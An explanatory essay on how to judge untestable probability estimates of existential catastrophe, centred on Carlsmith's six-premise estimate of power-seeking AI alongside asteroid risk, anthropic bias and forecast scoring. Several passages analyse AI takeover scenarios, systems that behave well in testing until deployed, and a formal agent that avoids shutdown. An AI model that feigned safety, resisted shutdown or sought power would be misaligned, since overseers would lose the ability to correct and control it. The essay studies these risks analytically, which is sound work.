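# How to assess subjective probability estimates of existential catastrophe that cannot be tested empirically

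## What these estimates are and how they are built

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would also count, as would a permanent dystopia in which people survive but lose most of what the future could have held. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers and risk analysts have published estimates of how likely such an event is, from causes that include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. These estimates differ enormously. For AI alone, the point estimates in Aird's (2020) database range from 0.05% to 50%.

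Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting cases, because an existential catastrophe has never happened. Many of the best-known estimates rest on somebody's judgement, and some come from multiplying several judgements together. To assess such an estimate, a reader first has to know which event it refers to, what kind of probability it is, and what went into it.

### The event

The definition above comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simplest alternative, which counts only human extinction. One reason to reject it is that a permanent worldwide tyranny over ten billion people would ruin humanity's prospects without causing extinction.

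The wider definition is less precise. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate for AI is the main example below, uses a loose version in which an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives his reasons for keeping it loose. If "potential" means the set of futures still open, then a tyrant who could choose a splendid future but never will has not destroyed any potential. If it means the expected value of the future, then discovering that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, like Ord, leaves the problem unsolved.

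A loose definition of existential catastrophe is tolerable for most purposes, but the threshold matters when comparing estimates. Some estimates are for extinction and others are for the collapse of civilisation, which is a lower threshold and therefore at least as probable. Two people with the same view of the world can publish quite different figures just because they used different thresholds.

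### Credences, conditions and odds

A frequentist probability reflects how often something happens over many repetitions. A subjective or Bayesian probability, usually called a credence, is how strongly a person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person revises it as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, observe that the subjective notion dominates the study of existential risk, although public health still relies on frequencies. They add that anyone who states a subjective probability should give reasons for it, so that others can challenge those reasons.

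A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and adding another event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Say there is a 50% chance of heavy rain tonight, a 40% chance that the river floods if it rains, and a 50% chance that the road closes if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier events have happened. If the river never floods without rain, its overall chance of flooding tonight is only 20%, and using that 20% in place of the 40% would give 5%, half the right answer.

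An estimate reached this way is a multiplicative estimate. The probabilities multiplied together are its component probabilities, and their product, the figure people quote, is the headline estimate.

A probability can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. So 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Odds make it easy to revise a credence using Bayes' theorem. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, someone at 5% who meets evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true should move from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 2 to 19, which is about 9.5%.

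### Grading a forecast

For ordinary forecasts, we have good ways to tell whether to trust a person's credences. One is to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she gave a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

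Scoring rules grade each forecast against its outcome and reward informativeness too. The two common ones, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and a lower score is better, are these:

- The Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.
- The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. The same forecast scores about 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry.

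Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real credence. If her credence is q and she announces p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Someone who gave 1% to an event that then occurred gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a logarithmic score of 4.6. If she had said 0%, her logarithmic score would be infinite.

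Scoring works poorly for estimates of existential risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by some date at 5%, another puts it at 10%, and the date passes safely. Their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the lower estimate scores slightly better. It would probably have done so even if 10% had been the better-judged estimate. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the estimates.

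### Where the numbers come from

Beard and colleagues examined 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods behind them into ten types. They informally graded each type for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. Most estimates a reader will meet use one of five approaches.

Where there is a record of past events, analysts can extrapolate from it. For large asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions, they can count the events in the geological record and divide by the number of years it covers. If the extreme event has no precedent, they can assume that severity follows some regular distribution, fit it to smaller events, and use its tail to estimate the probability of the extreme one, as researchers have done for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.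 The data also cannot include any event that would have wiped out the observers. Beard and colleagues rate this approach low on everything except accessibility.

Large scientific models, such as those for climate, influenza or the orbits of near-Earth objects, score much higher in this grading. But few groups in the field have the resources to adapt one, and most were never meant for extreme cases. When a climate model run produces a catastrophe, experts can reasonably disagree about whether it shows a real risk or a fault in the model.

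Expert surveys pool many opinions, usually by taking the median. They were the dominant method for AI when Beard and colleagues wrote. Pooling can cancel individual errors if the experts don't share them, but that condition is hard to meet in small communities where everyone has read everyone else's work. A less obvious problem is that multiplying the median probability that superintelligent AI will arrive by the median probability that it would then cause extinction can give a quite different result from the median probability of extinction by that route.

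In direct judgement, one person weighs what they know and names a figure. The most familiar example is Ord's set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. Ord asks readers to take from these only the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird thought even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also could not tell whether the AI estimate covered only systems that seize control against their makers' wishes, or also misuse and a slow drift into a world run by machines. Ord argues for his views at length,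 but his table gives no component probabilities, so a reader who thinks 1 in 10 is too high has little specific to dispute.

The remaining approach is to multiply the probabilities of separate steps. An unprecedented event may be the last in a chain of more familiar events, in which case the chain rule gives its probability. One analyst estimated the chance of nuclear war arising from a Cuban-style missile crisis by multiplying four such probabilities. Others split the chance that research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic into the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance of a biosecurity failure. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of authors applied the same simple model to the influenza question and still reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

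Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) pointed out in a published reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (GCRI, 2020), that in these gradings the methods with better results are generally harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), and it partly explains why the field relies so much on opinion. In the original review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, drew at least partly on someone's subjective view without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

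### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate is a product of probabilities that he assigned by direct judgement. He wrote it in April 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how seriously to take the danger from AI. In his scenario, people build AI systems that plan and act, the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, they gain power because power helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control. He set the deadline at 2070, partly to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

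Each premise below is conditional on all the ones before it.

1. **By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems: 65%.** These would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand accurately enough what gaining power over people would allow them to do. The 65% is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report and invites readers to substitute their own.
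2. **There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.** He expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want done. The other 20% is mostly the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do the same work.
3. **It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.** Developers using current methods select for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding a system's objectives, and that pushes the number up. Against this, he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release.
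4. **Some deployed systems do seek power, and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.** If the first three premises hold, tempting but unsafe systems are available, and he expects the less responsible actors to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. He keeps 35% back because smaller accidents should come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have every reason to avoid mistakes on this scale.
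5. **The power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.** A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a very long way from losing the planet. Still, a world that has already let things go that far is in bad shape, and he is not confident that it would recover its grip.
6. **This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.** He admits that he has not thought about this one very much, but finds it very likely that losing control unintentionally and for ever would ruin most of the future's value.

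The running product goes from 65% to 52%, then to 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit every premise. The estimate excludes other kinds of AI disaster, such as a group of people using obedient systems to take over. His 5% and Ord's 1 in 10 therefore conflict less than they appear to, because their deadlines are fifty years apart and they may cover different scenarios.

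In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives no new credences for the six premises, and they cannot be worked out from the total. Doubling premise 3 from 40% to 80% would raise the product to 10.3%, and raising the first five premises to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% would have nearly the same effect. The first change would mean that he had changed his mind dramatically about a single technical question, while the second would mean that he had become mildly more pessimistic overall. A critic would want to argue with these two positions quite differently.

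Carlsmith's more recent statement is vaguer still. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in November 2025 as he was about to join that AI company, he gave the technology such companies are building a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline or premises and did not limit the claim to power-seeking. Almost any probability from 10% up would fit it. The 2021 figure no longer reflects what he believes, but it is the better one to examine because he set out all its parts and gave a reason for each.

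### What he claims for the numbers

He calls the estimate "highly-unstable" and says the credences should be "held very lightly". He also says the premises are worded too loosely to be the kind of forecasts a prediction market would need. He lists several ways that multiplying many judgements can mislead, and reports that the total ranges from about 1% to 40% depending on whether the inputs are set low or high.

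He gives numbers because he thinks vague words are worse. Two people can agree that AI poses a "significant risk" while one means 1% and the other 40%, and they may never find out. If they each give six numbers, they can discover that they disagree only about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and discuss that. He seems to have still held this view in 2025, when he used the word "significant" and immediately explained it in brackets.

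Carlsmith offered his estimate to start a productive argument, and this modest purpose affects how others may use it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish several uses of a risk estimate. A cost-benefit analysis of a policy requires an accurate probability, ranking dangers requires only a rough sense of which is likelier, and reaching provisional agreement requires even less. They warn that a number made for one of these uses is easy to misapply in another. Entering Carlsmith's 5% into a cost-benefit calculation would require more accuracy than he claimed for it.

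## Sorting the components by what could test them

A multiplicative estimate can mix quantities that scientists measure with quantities that nobody will ever observe. Before arguing over the numbers, a reader should therefore ask what observation would count for or against each component's stated probability. The observation must bear on the probability itself, not just show whether the event happened. If it rains after a forecaster said 30%, we learn little about whether 30% was a good figure.

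### Asteroids as the favourable case

The chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation has at least three components: the chance that a large one is on course to hit the Earth, the chance that nobody deflects it, and the chance that the impact brings civilisation down.

Astronomers can test the impact rate in several ways. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of five million asteroids, drawn from a model of the real population, over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. There are roughly 22,800 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, so one of them should hit about every 11,000 years. One hit more or fewer in the simulation would have changed the rate by a third. But their estimate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, as do six of the seven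 earlier estimates they list, which go back to 1941.

Smaller asteroids provide a separate check, because objects about ten metres across explode in the atmosphere often enough for satellites to record them. The two methods disagree at this size. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), the population model that Nugent and colleagues used, implies one such impact about every 17 years, while the satellite records suggest one about every 10 years. Its successor, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), gives about a quarter of the satellite rate. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, put several records on a common scale and found observed rates on Earth between 2 and 21 times the modelled rate. They suspect that comets missing from the model explain part of the gap.

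This component is testable because two groups measured the same quantity in different ways, got different answers, and can now look for the cause. Their disagreement concerns ten-metre objects, which do not threaten civilisation. For asteroids more than a kilometre across, *NEOMOD 3* gives between 1.5 and 1.75 impacts per million years.

The other two components are harder to test. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid is fairly well known, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that humanity would deflect it. Nugent and colleagues say that researchers can hardly validate models of the global consequences because they have so little data. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are more optimistic. They treat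 asteroids as the one existential risk that people can calculate, since nuclear tests and some physics indicate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin global agriculture. That may give a threshold for a ruined harvest, but whether civilisation would recover depends on how people respond, which nuclear tests don't measure.

### When extrapolation from small events fails

Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and no very large ones, so part of their confidence about large impacts comes from extrapolating from small ones. That is reasonable if the same process produces both small and large events and stays much the same over time.

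Terrorism meets neither condition. titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extrapolating this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, which changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion across seven orders of magnitude. Anyone trying to kill the whole species would also presumably need a weapon quite unlike those used in most of the recorded attacks.

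Long extrapolations can be unreliable even in pure physics. Cheng and Scolnic found that different records of lunar impacts imply rates for ten-metre objects that differ by two orders of magnitude, mainly because some rates are extrapolated from far smaller objects.

The method is close to useless for AI. A count of deaths from existing systems would be too small to show a trend, as titotal says, and it would cover only today's technology, not the later systems that people worry about.

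### Why most of the other components are harder to test

Carlsmith's premises have no equivalent of the satellite record. There are several reasons for this, and they don't all apply to every premise.

An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so we will never have a frequency to compare with the stated probability. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

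Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody will be left to score them. Any score will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest probability.

A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition fails. If power-seeking AI never does a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 cannot be scored. Each premise in a chain is conditional on the ones before it, so the later premises are the least likely to be tested.

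Many of the premises use words that two honest judges could apply differently, such as "strong incentives" or "much harder". More precise wording can create other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave this a combined probability of 96%. The question defines a match by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96%, but think the definition is too weak for the answer to matter to policy. Carlsmith would welcome more precise versions of his premises, but warns that too much precision can artificially narrow the scenarios they cover.

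Scoring a forecast in 2070 is too late to help anyone decide what to do now. Researchers have tried to get round this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, including predictions about Covid-19 policies. But its designers assume that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth. When there is little evidence to find, careful forecasters may only converge on a number they have all already heard.

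People also dispute the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency. For car insurers the problem is mild, since different sets of past drivers might give answers that differ by 20%. For a possible Greek exit from the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions as reference classes. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn anything from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right for the headline estimate, but less so for some of the components. Premises 4 and 5 depend partly on how societies respond to dangerous technology, and for those Carlsmith can at least cite the cutbacks in nuclear power after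 reactor accidents.

Finally, an estimate can change what people do. If a frightening estimate leads people to take precautions and no catastrophe follows, the estimate may have been too high, or the precautions may have worked. In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader explains why this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody responds, then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people create it and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. Anyone quoting a risk from AI should therefore say how much precaution it assumes. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, for instance, already allows for the precautions he expects smaller accidents to prompt.

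### Can survivors trust their own history?

Estimating a risk from the historical record is also difficult because we can only observe histories that humanity survived. If a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to study it. Scholars disagree about whether this biases the record.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-sterilising events are very rare, because any observers would look back on an unbroken past however common such events were. To avoid this problem, they use the Earth's rather late formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From this they derive an upper limit of about one such event per billion years.

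In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extend the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and supernovae, and conclude that observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of events that can kill all observers. In one of their examples, each period has a 1 in 2 chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. A period then has a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives and a 50% chance of no eruption. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 1 in 11 periods (5 out of every 55), which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

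Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but rejects the conclusion, which leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose people look back on eleven periods, find one eruption, and compare two possible true rates, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11 per period. Given that they survived, finding just one eruption is about four times as probable under the higher rate. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable under the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Counting eruptions without considering survival gives the same ratio.

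The main question is whether your own survival counts as ordinary evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She reads the same geological record and estimates the eruption rate from it as she would estimate the bias of a coin. A human who knows everything she knows has no reason to reach a different estimate. Thomas admits that this argument relies on the disputed principle that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist.

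The dispute makes very little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reason from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been above 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been below one in a million. They then correct for the supposed bias. If early humans became capable of science through a single lucky development, the correction changes their limits by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early and would have a short history. The bias becomes severe only if science requires a long and almost fixed length of time, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks there would be no bias even then.

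We can learn little from any of this about AI or engineered pandemics, because long survival is evidence only about dangers that were present throughout it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits do not cover dangers from new technology, and Tegmark and Bostrom say the same of theirs.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The table below lists Carlsmith's premises. The second column gives the probability, calculated from his credences, that each premise's conditions will hold and therefore that anyone will be able to test it.

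| Premise and credence | Chance that its conditions hold | What could settle it, and when | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The relevant systems become possible and affordable (65%) | No conditions | A working system could show it true on any day; only the end of 2070 could show it false | Which tasks count as bringing power, and whether a system really makes plans |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%) | 65% | What companies and governments build and buy, up to 2070 | How strong "strong" is |
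| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones (40%) | 52% | Partly, developers' experience of trying to build both | Whether a well-behaved system is safe, and how much harder "much harder" is |
| 4. Power-seeking systems do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%) | 20.8% | A running total of losses, up to 2070 | Whether a system was seeking power, malfunctioning or obeying a person |
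| 5. Practically all of humanity permanently loses power (40%) | 13.5% | Regaining control would count against it; nothing could fully confirm it | Whether the loss is permanent |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%) | 5.4% | No observation by itself | Whether the future that the systems create is a bad one |

Premise 4 is the only one with a number in it, a threshold for damage. Carlsmith puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion in 2021 dollars, so the threshold is high but comparable to the cost of a past disaster. After a large loss, investigators would find it hard to determine whether a system had pursued power because of a fault in its objectives, and the company that built it would probably offer a different explanation.

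Premise 3 matters more and is much harder to test. It could be true, for example, because unsafe systems pretend to be safe until somebody deploys them. Carlsmith isn't sure how common this would be. But to the extent that it happens, systems would behave well in testing whether the premise was true or false, so good behaviour would be weak evidence either way. Catching a system misbehaving in a test is better evidence, but it would not show how hard it is to build a safe one.

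Assessing premise 6 requires a moral judgement as well as facts. Carlsmith mentions that someone might expect very intelligent systems to arrive at good goals on their own, or think that conscious and contented machines would make the future worthwhile. Such a person could watch the same events as Carlsmith and disagree about whether they were a catastrophe. This hardly affects the total probability, since raising the premise's probability from 95% to 100% only moves the total from 5.1% to 5.4%.

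Premise 1, then, is the only one that is sure to face a test.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose premise 1 comes true. A forecaster who had given it 95% would look only slightly better than Carlsmith, who gave it 65%, because the outcome was 0.95/0.65, or 1.46, times as probable on her view as on his. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to have the right probability should now be 59% confident that hers is right. Reaching 95% confidence would take eight such successes in a row, but premise 1 can be tested only once.

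We would learn more if 2070 passed and premise 1 turned out to be false. Carlsmith gives that outcome a probability of 0.35, seven times the rival estimate of 0.05, so someone who began with even odds between the two views would move to 87.5% in his favour. A forecaster who gives an extreme probability stands to lose much more credibility if wrong than they would gain if right.

Carlsmith's headline estimate of 5% is even harder to test than premise 1. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, that outcome favors an estimate of 1% over his 5% by a ratio of only 0.99/0.95. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would then give the 1% estimate a 51% chance.

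### Exaggerated small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in practice even a long record of forecasts could not reveal whether a person habitually exaggerates small risks. In principle, many outcomes might show more than one does, because a person with this habit might exaggerate small risks on every topic.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a floor ε, here 1%. They ask how many forecasts F would need for a 95% chance of a better average score than G.

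G goes wrong only on events with true probabilities below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. G's expected loss on those events is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so its average loss over all events is roughly ε² or ε³, respectively. Scores also vary by chance, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1, so an average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). To detect G's loss, this standard deviation has to be smaller than the average loss. With ε = 0.01, that requires around 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and around 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

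These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Nearly all the variance comes from luck on ordinary questions, where both forecasters are perfect, and F can fall behind just because her set contained more surprises. If both forecast the same events, that luck cancels, because they give the same probability to every event above 1% and so get the same score on it.

To see how much difference this makes, let d be G's logarithmic score minus F's on a single event. Lower scores are better, so a positive d favours F. If the true probability p is at least ε, d is zero. If p is below ε, there are two possibilities:

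- With probability 1 − p the event does not happen, and d is about ε − p, a small gain for F.
- With probability p the event happens, and d is ln(p/ε), which is negative, because G's higher forecast did better.

Averaged over all events, d has a mean of ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the mean has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average:

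ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(ε²/(4N)), which gives N = 4 × 1.645²/ε² ≈ 11/ε²

With ε at 1%, that is about 108,000 forecasts instead of a hundred million. The formula approximates the total with a bell curve, which makes this count a little low. A more exact calculation gives almost 140,000. For the Brier score, the same steps give about 8/ε², or 81,000 forecasts instead of a trillion.

The answer is so much smaller because the test only has to tell two counts apart. Of 108,000 events, about 1,080 have true probabilities below 1%. G's forecasts imply that 10.8 of those will happen, and F's imply 5.4. Someone who asked only about rare events could therefore detect G's exaggeration with 1,000 to 1,500 questions. A worse exaggeration would take even fewer questions to detect. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that actually have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, and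 G's forecasts imply only a 5% probability of that result.

So the exaggeration is detectable in principle, but much of the argument still holds. A forecaster who answered one mixed question a day would need almost 300 years to answer 108,000. With a floor of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the forecaster would need about a billion mixed questions, or 108,000 about rare events. Those events would also have to resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for skill at forecasting them to imply skill at forecasting it. A larger sample would not solve this reference-class problem.

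The argument also applies less to Carlsmith's premises than to his headline estimate. His component probabilities run from 40% to 95%, and errors in that range show up after fairly few claims. If 80% of a set of claims come true, a forecaster who gives each claim 80% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who gives each 65% after about 90 claims. Splitting a small probability into moderate ones therefore lets others check whether a person is generally good at estimating probabilities in that range, though it can't show that the skill carries over to a question like premise 3.

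## Which errors can be found and which cannot

A second author could give Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 95, 95, 20, 50, 60 and 95% and get the same product as he did, 5.1%. If both published only their headline estimates, readers could not tell that they disagree about every premise except the last.

Carlsmith and the second author both expect to avoid a catastrophe, but for different reasons. Carlsmith thinks the most likely reason is that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070 (35%), followed by safe versions not being much harder to build (31%). The second author puts these reasons at 5% and 72%.

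The two authors' estimates would also diverge as new evidence came in. If premises 1 and 2 came true, Carlsmith's estimate would rise to 9.9% and the second author's to only 5.7%. If power-seeking systems then did a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's estimate would be 38% and the second author's 57%. But if 2070 passes without a catastrophe, their headline estimates will get the same score.

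This is a version of the Duhem–Quine thesis. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, we cannot tell by logic alone which of them is false. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another new planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

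The astronomers could use a telescope to look for the new planet where it was predicted to be, but most of Carlsmith's premises can't be checked separately like this. He gave a 95% chance of no catastrophe by 2070, so reaching that year safely would not count as a failed prediction. A historian might well be able to tell which premise had turned out false, for instance because nobody ever built the systems, but that would not show which credence was badly chosen.

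### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Suppose five component probabilities are each 20% too high, such as 48% when the right figure is 40%. Their product is then too high by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. If Carlsmith had made this mistake in his first five premises, the right figures would be roughly 54, 67, 33, 54 and 33%, and the overall probability would be 2.1%. Neither his figures nor the corrected ones look obviously unreasonable.

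Opposite errors can cancel completely. Carlsmith assigns 40% to both premise 3 and premise 5. If the correct values are 20% and 80%, he has doubled one and halved the other, and his overall estimate of 5.1% is still right. Even a perfect test of that estimate would not reveal either mistake.

Errors are less likely to cancel if they share a cause. Five independent errors of about 20%, some upward and some downward, typically combine to a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 to the power √5). But Carlsmith supplied all six credences himself, so their errors could share a cause. He reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind. A mood that lowered his credence in each of the first five premises by 28% would take his estimate from 5.1% to 1%.

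### What a critic can prove without waiting

Some errors can be found without observing any outcome. One is incoherence, where a person's probabilities contradict one another. Carlsmith's estimates contain a small example. In an appendix, he shortens his six-premise argument to three premises, dropping the one about incentives, and gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Any catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version must be at least as probable. But its probabilities multiply to 4.55%, which is less than the 5.1% for the six-premise version.

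This contradiction is probably due to rounding, and could be fixed either by changing the 20% to 23% or by lowering one of the original six credences. So even a proven contradiction shows only that some number has to change, not which one.

A critic can also check the facts behind a credence. Carlsmith's comparison of a trillion dollars to six Hurricane Katrinas assumes that the storm cost about $160 billion, which anyone can look up. Facts can go out of date. Hadshar (2023) reported in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes. Anyone who used that to justify a low credence would have to check that it was still true.

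Anyone can check a calculation by repeating it, and a careful reader can catch an invalid inference or a word that changes meaning during an argument. Sometimes a critic can show that an estimator ignored a condition or left out a route to catastrophe.

None of this can directly show that a credence is too high or too low. Someone who thinks premise 3 deserves 15% rather than 40% can give reasons, but in the end can only offer a different credence, as several of Carlsmith's reviewers did. In mixed cases, a critic finds a real fault in an argument that supports a premise, and everyone then has to judge how much to change the credence.

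### Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems

Arguments for premises 3 and 4 often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that agents with very different goals will therefore seek it. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that tend to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
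- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own argument. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

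Some researchers have tried to supply the missing argument with mathematics. The best-known theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and chooses the route with the greatest total reward. They define the power of a state s as:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is roughly the agent's ability to do well later, whatever it turns out to want.

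According to the theorems, a state with more options usually has more power, and under certain conditions, keeping options open is usually the best choice. "Usually" means for at least half of the ways to shuffle rewards among states, ignoring ties.

In a small example, a patient agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with nine states, in any of which it can stay. Shutdown and the nine states each have a different reward, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. If we shuffle the rewards at random, the highest lands on shutdown one time in ten, so the agent avoids shutdown nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues conjecture from results like this that such agents tend to accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment.

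Thorstad objects that the argument needs a different conclusion, because an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anybody. An agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power in Turner's sense, since it wants to be in a good position to save them.

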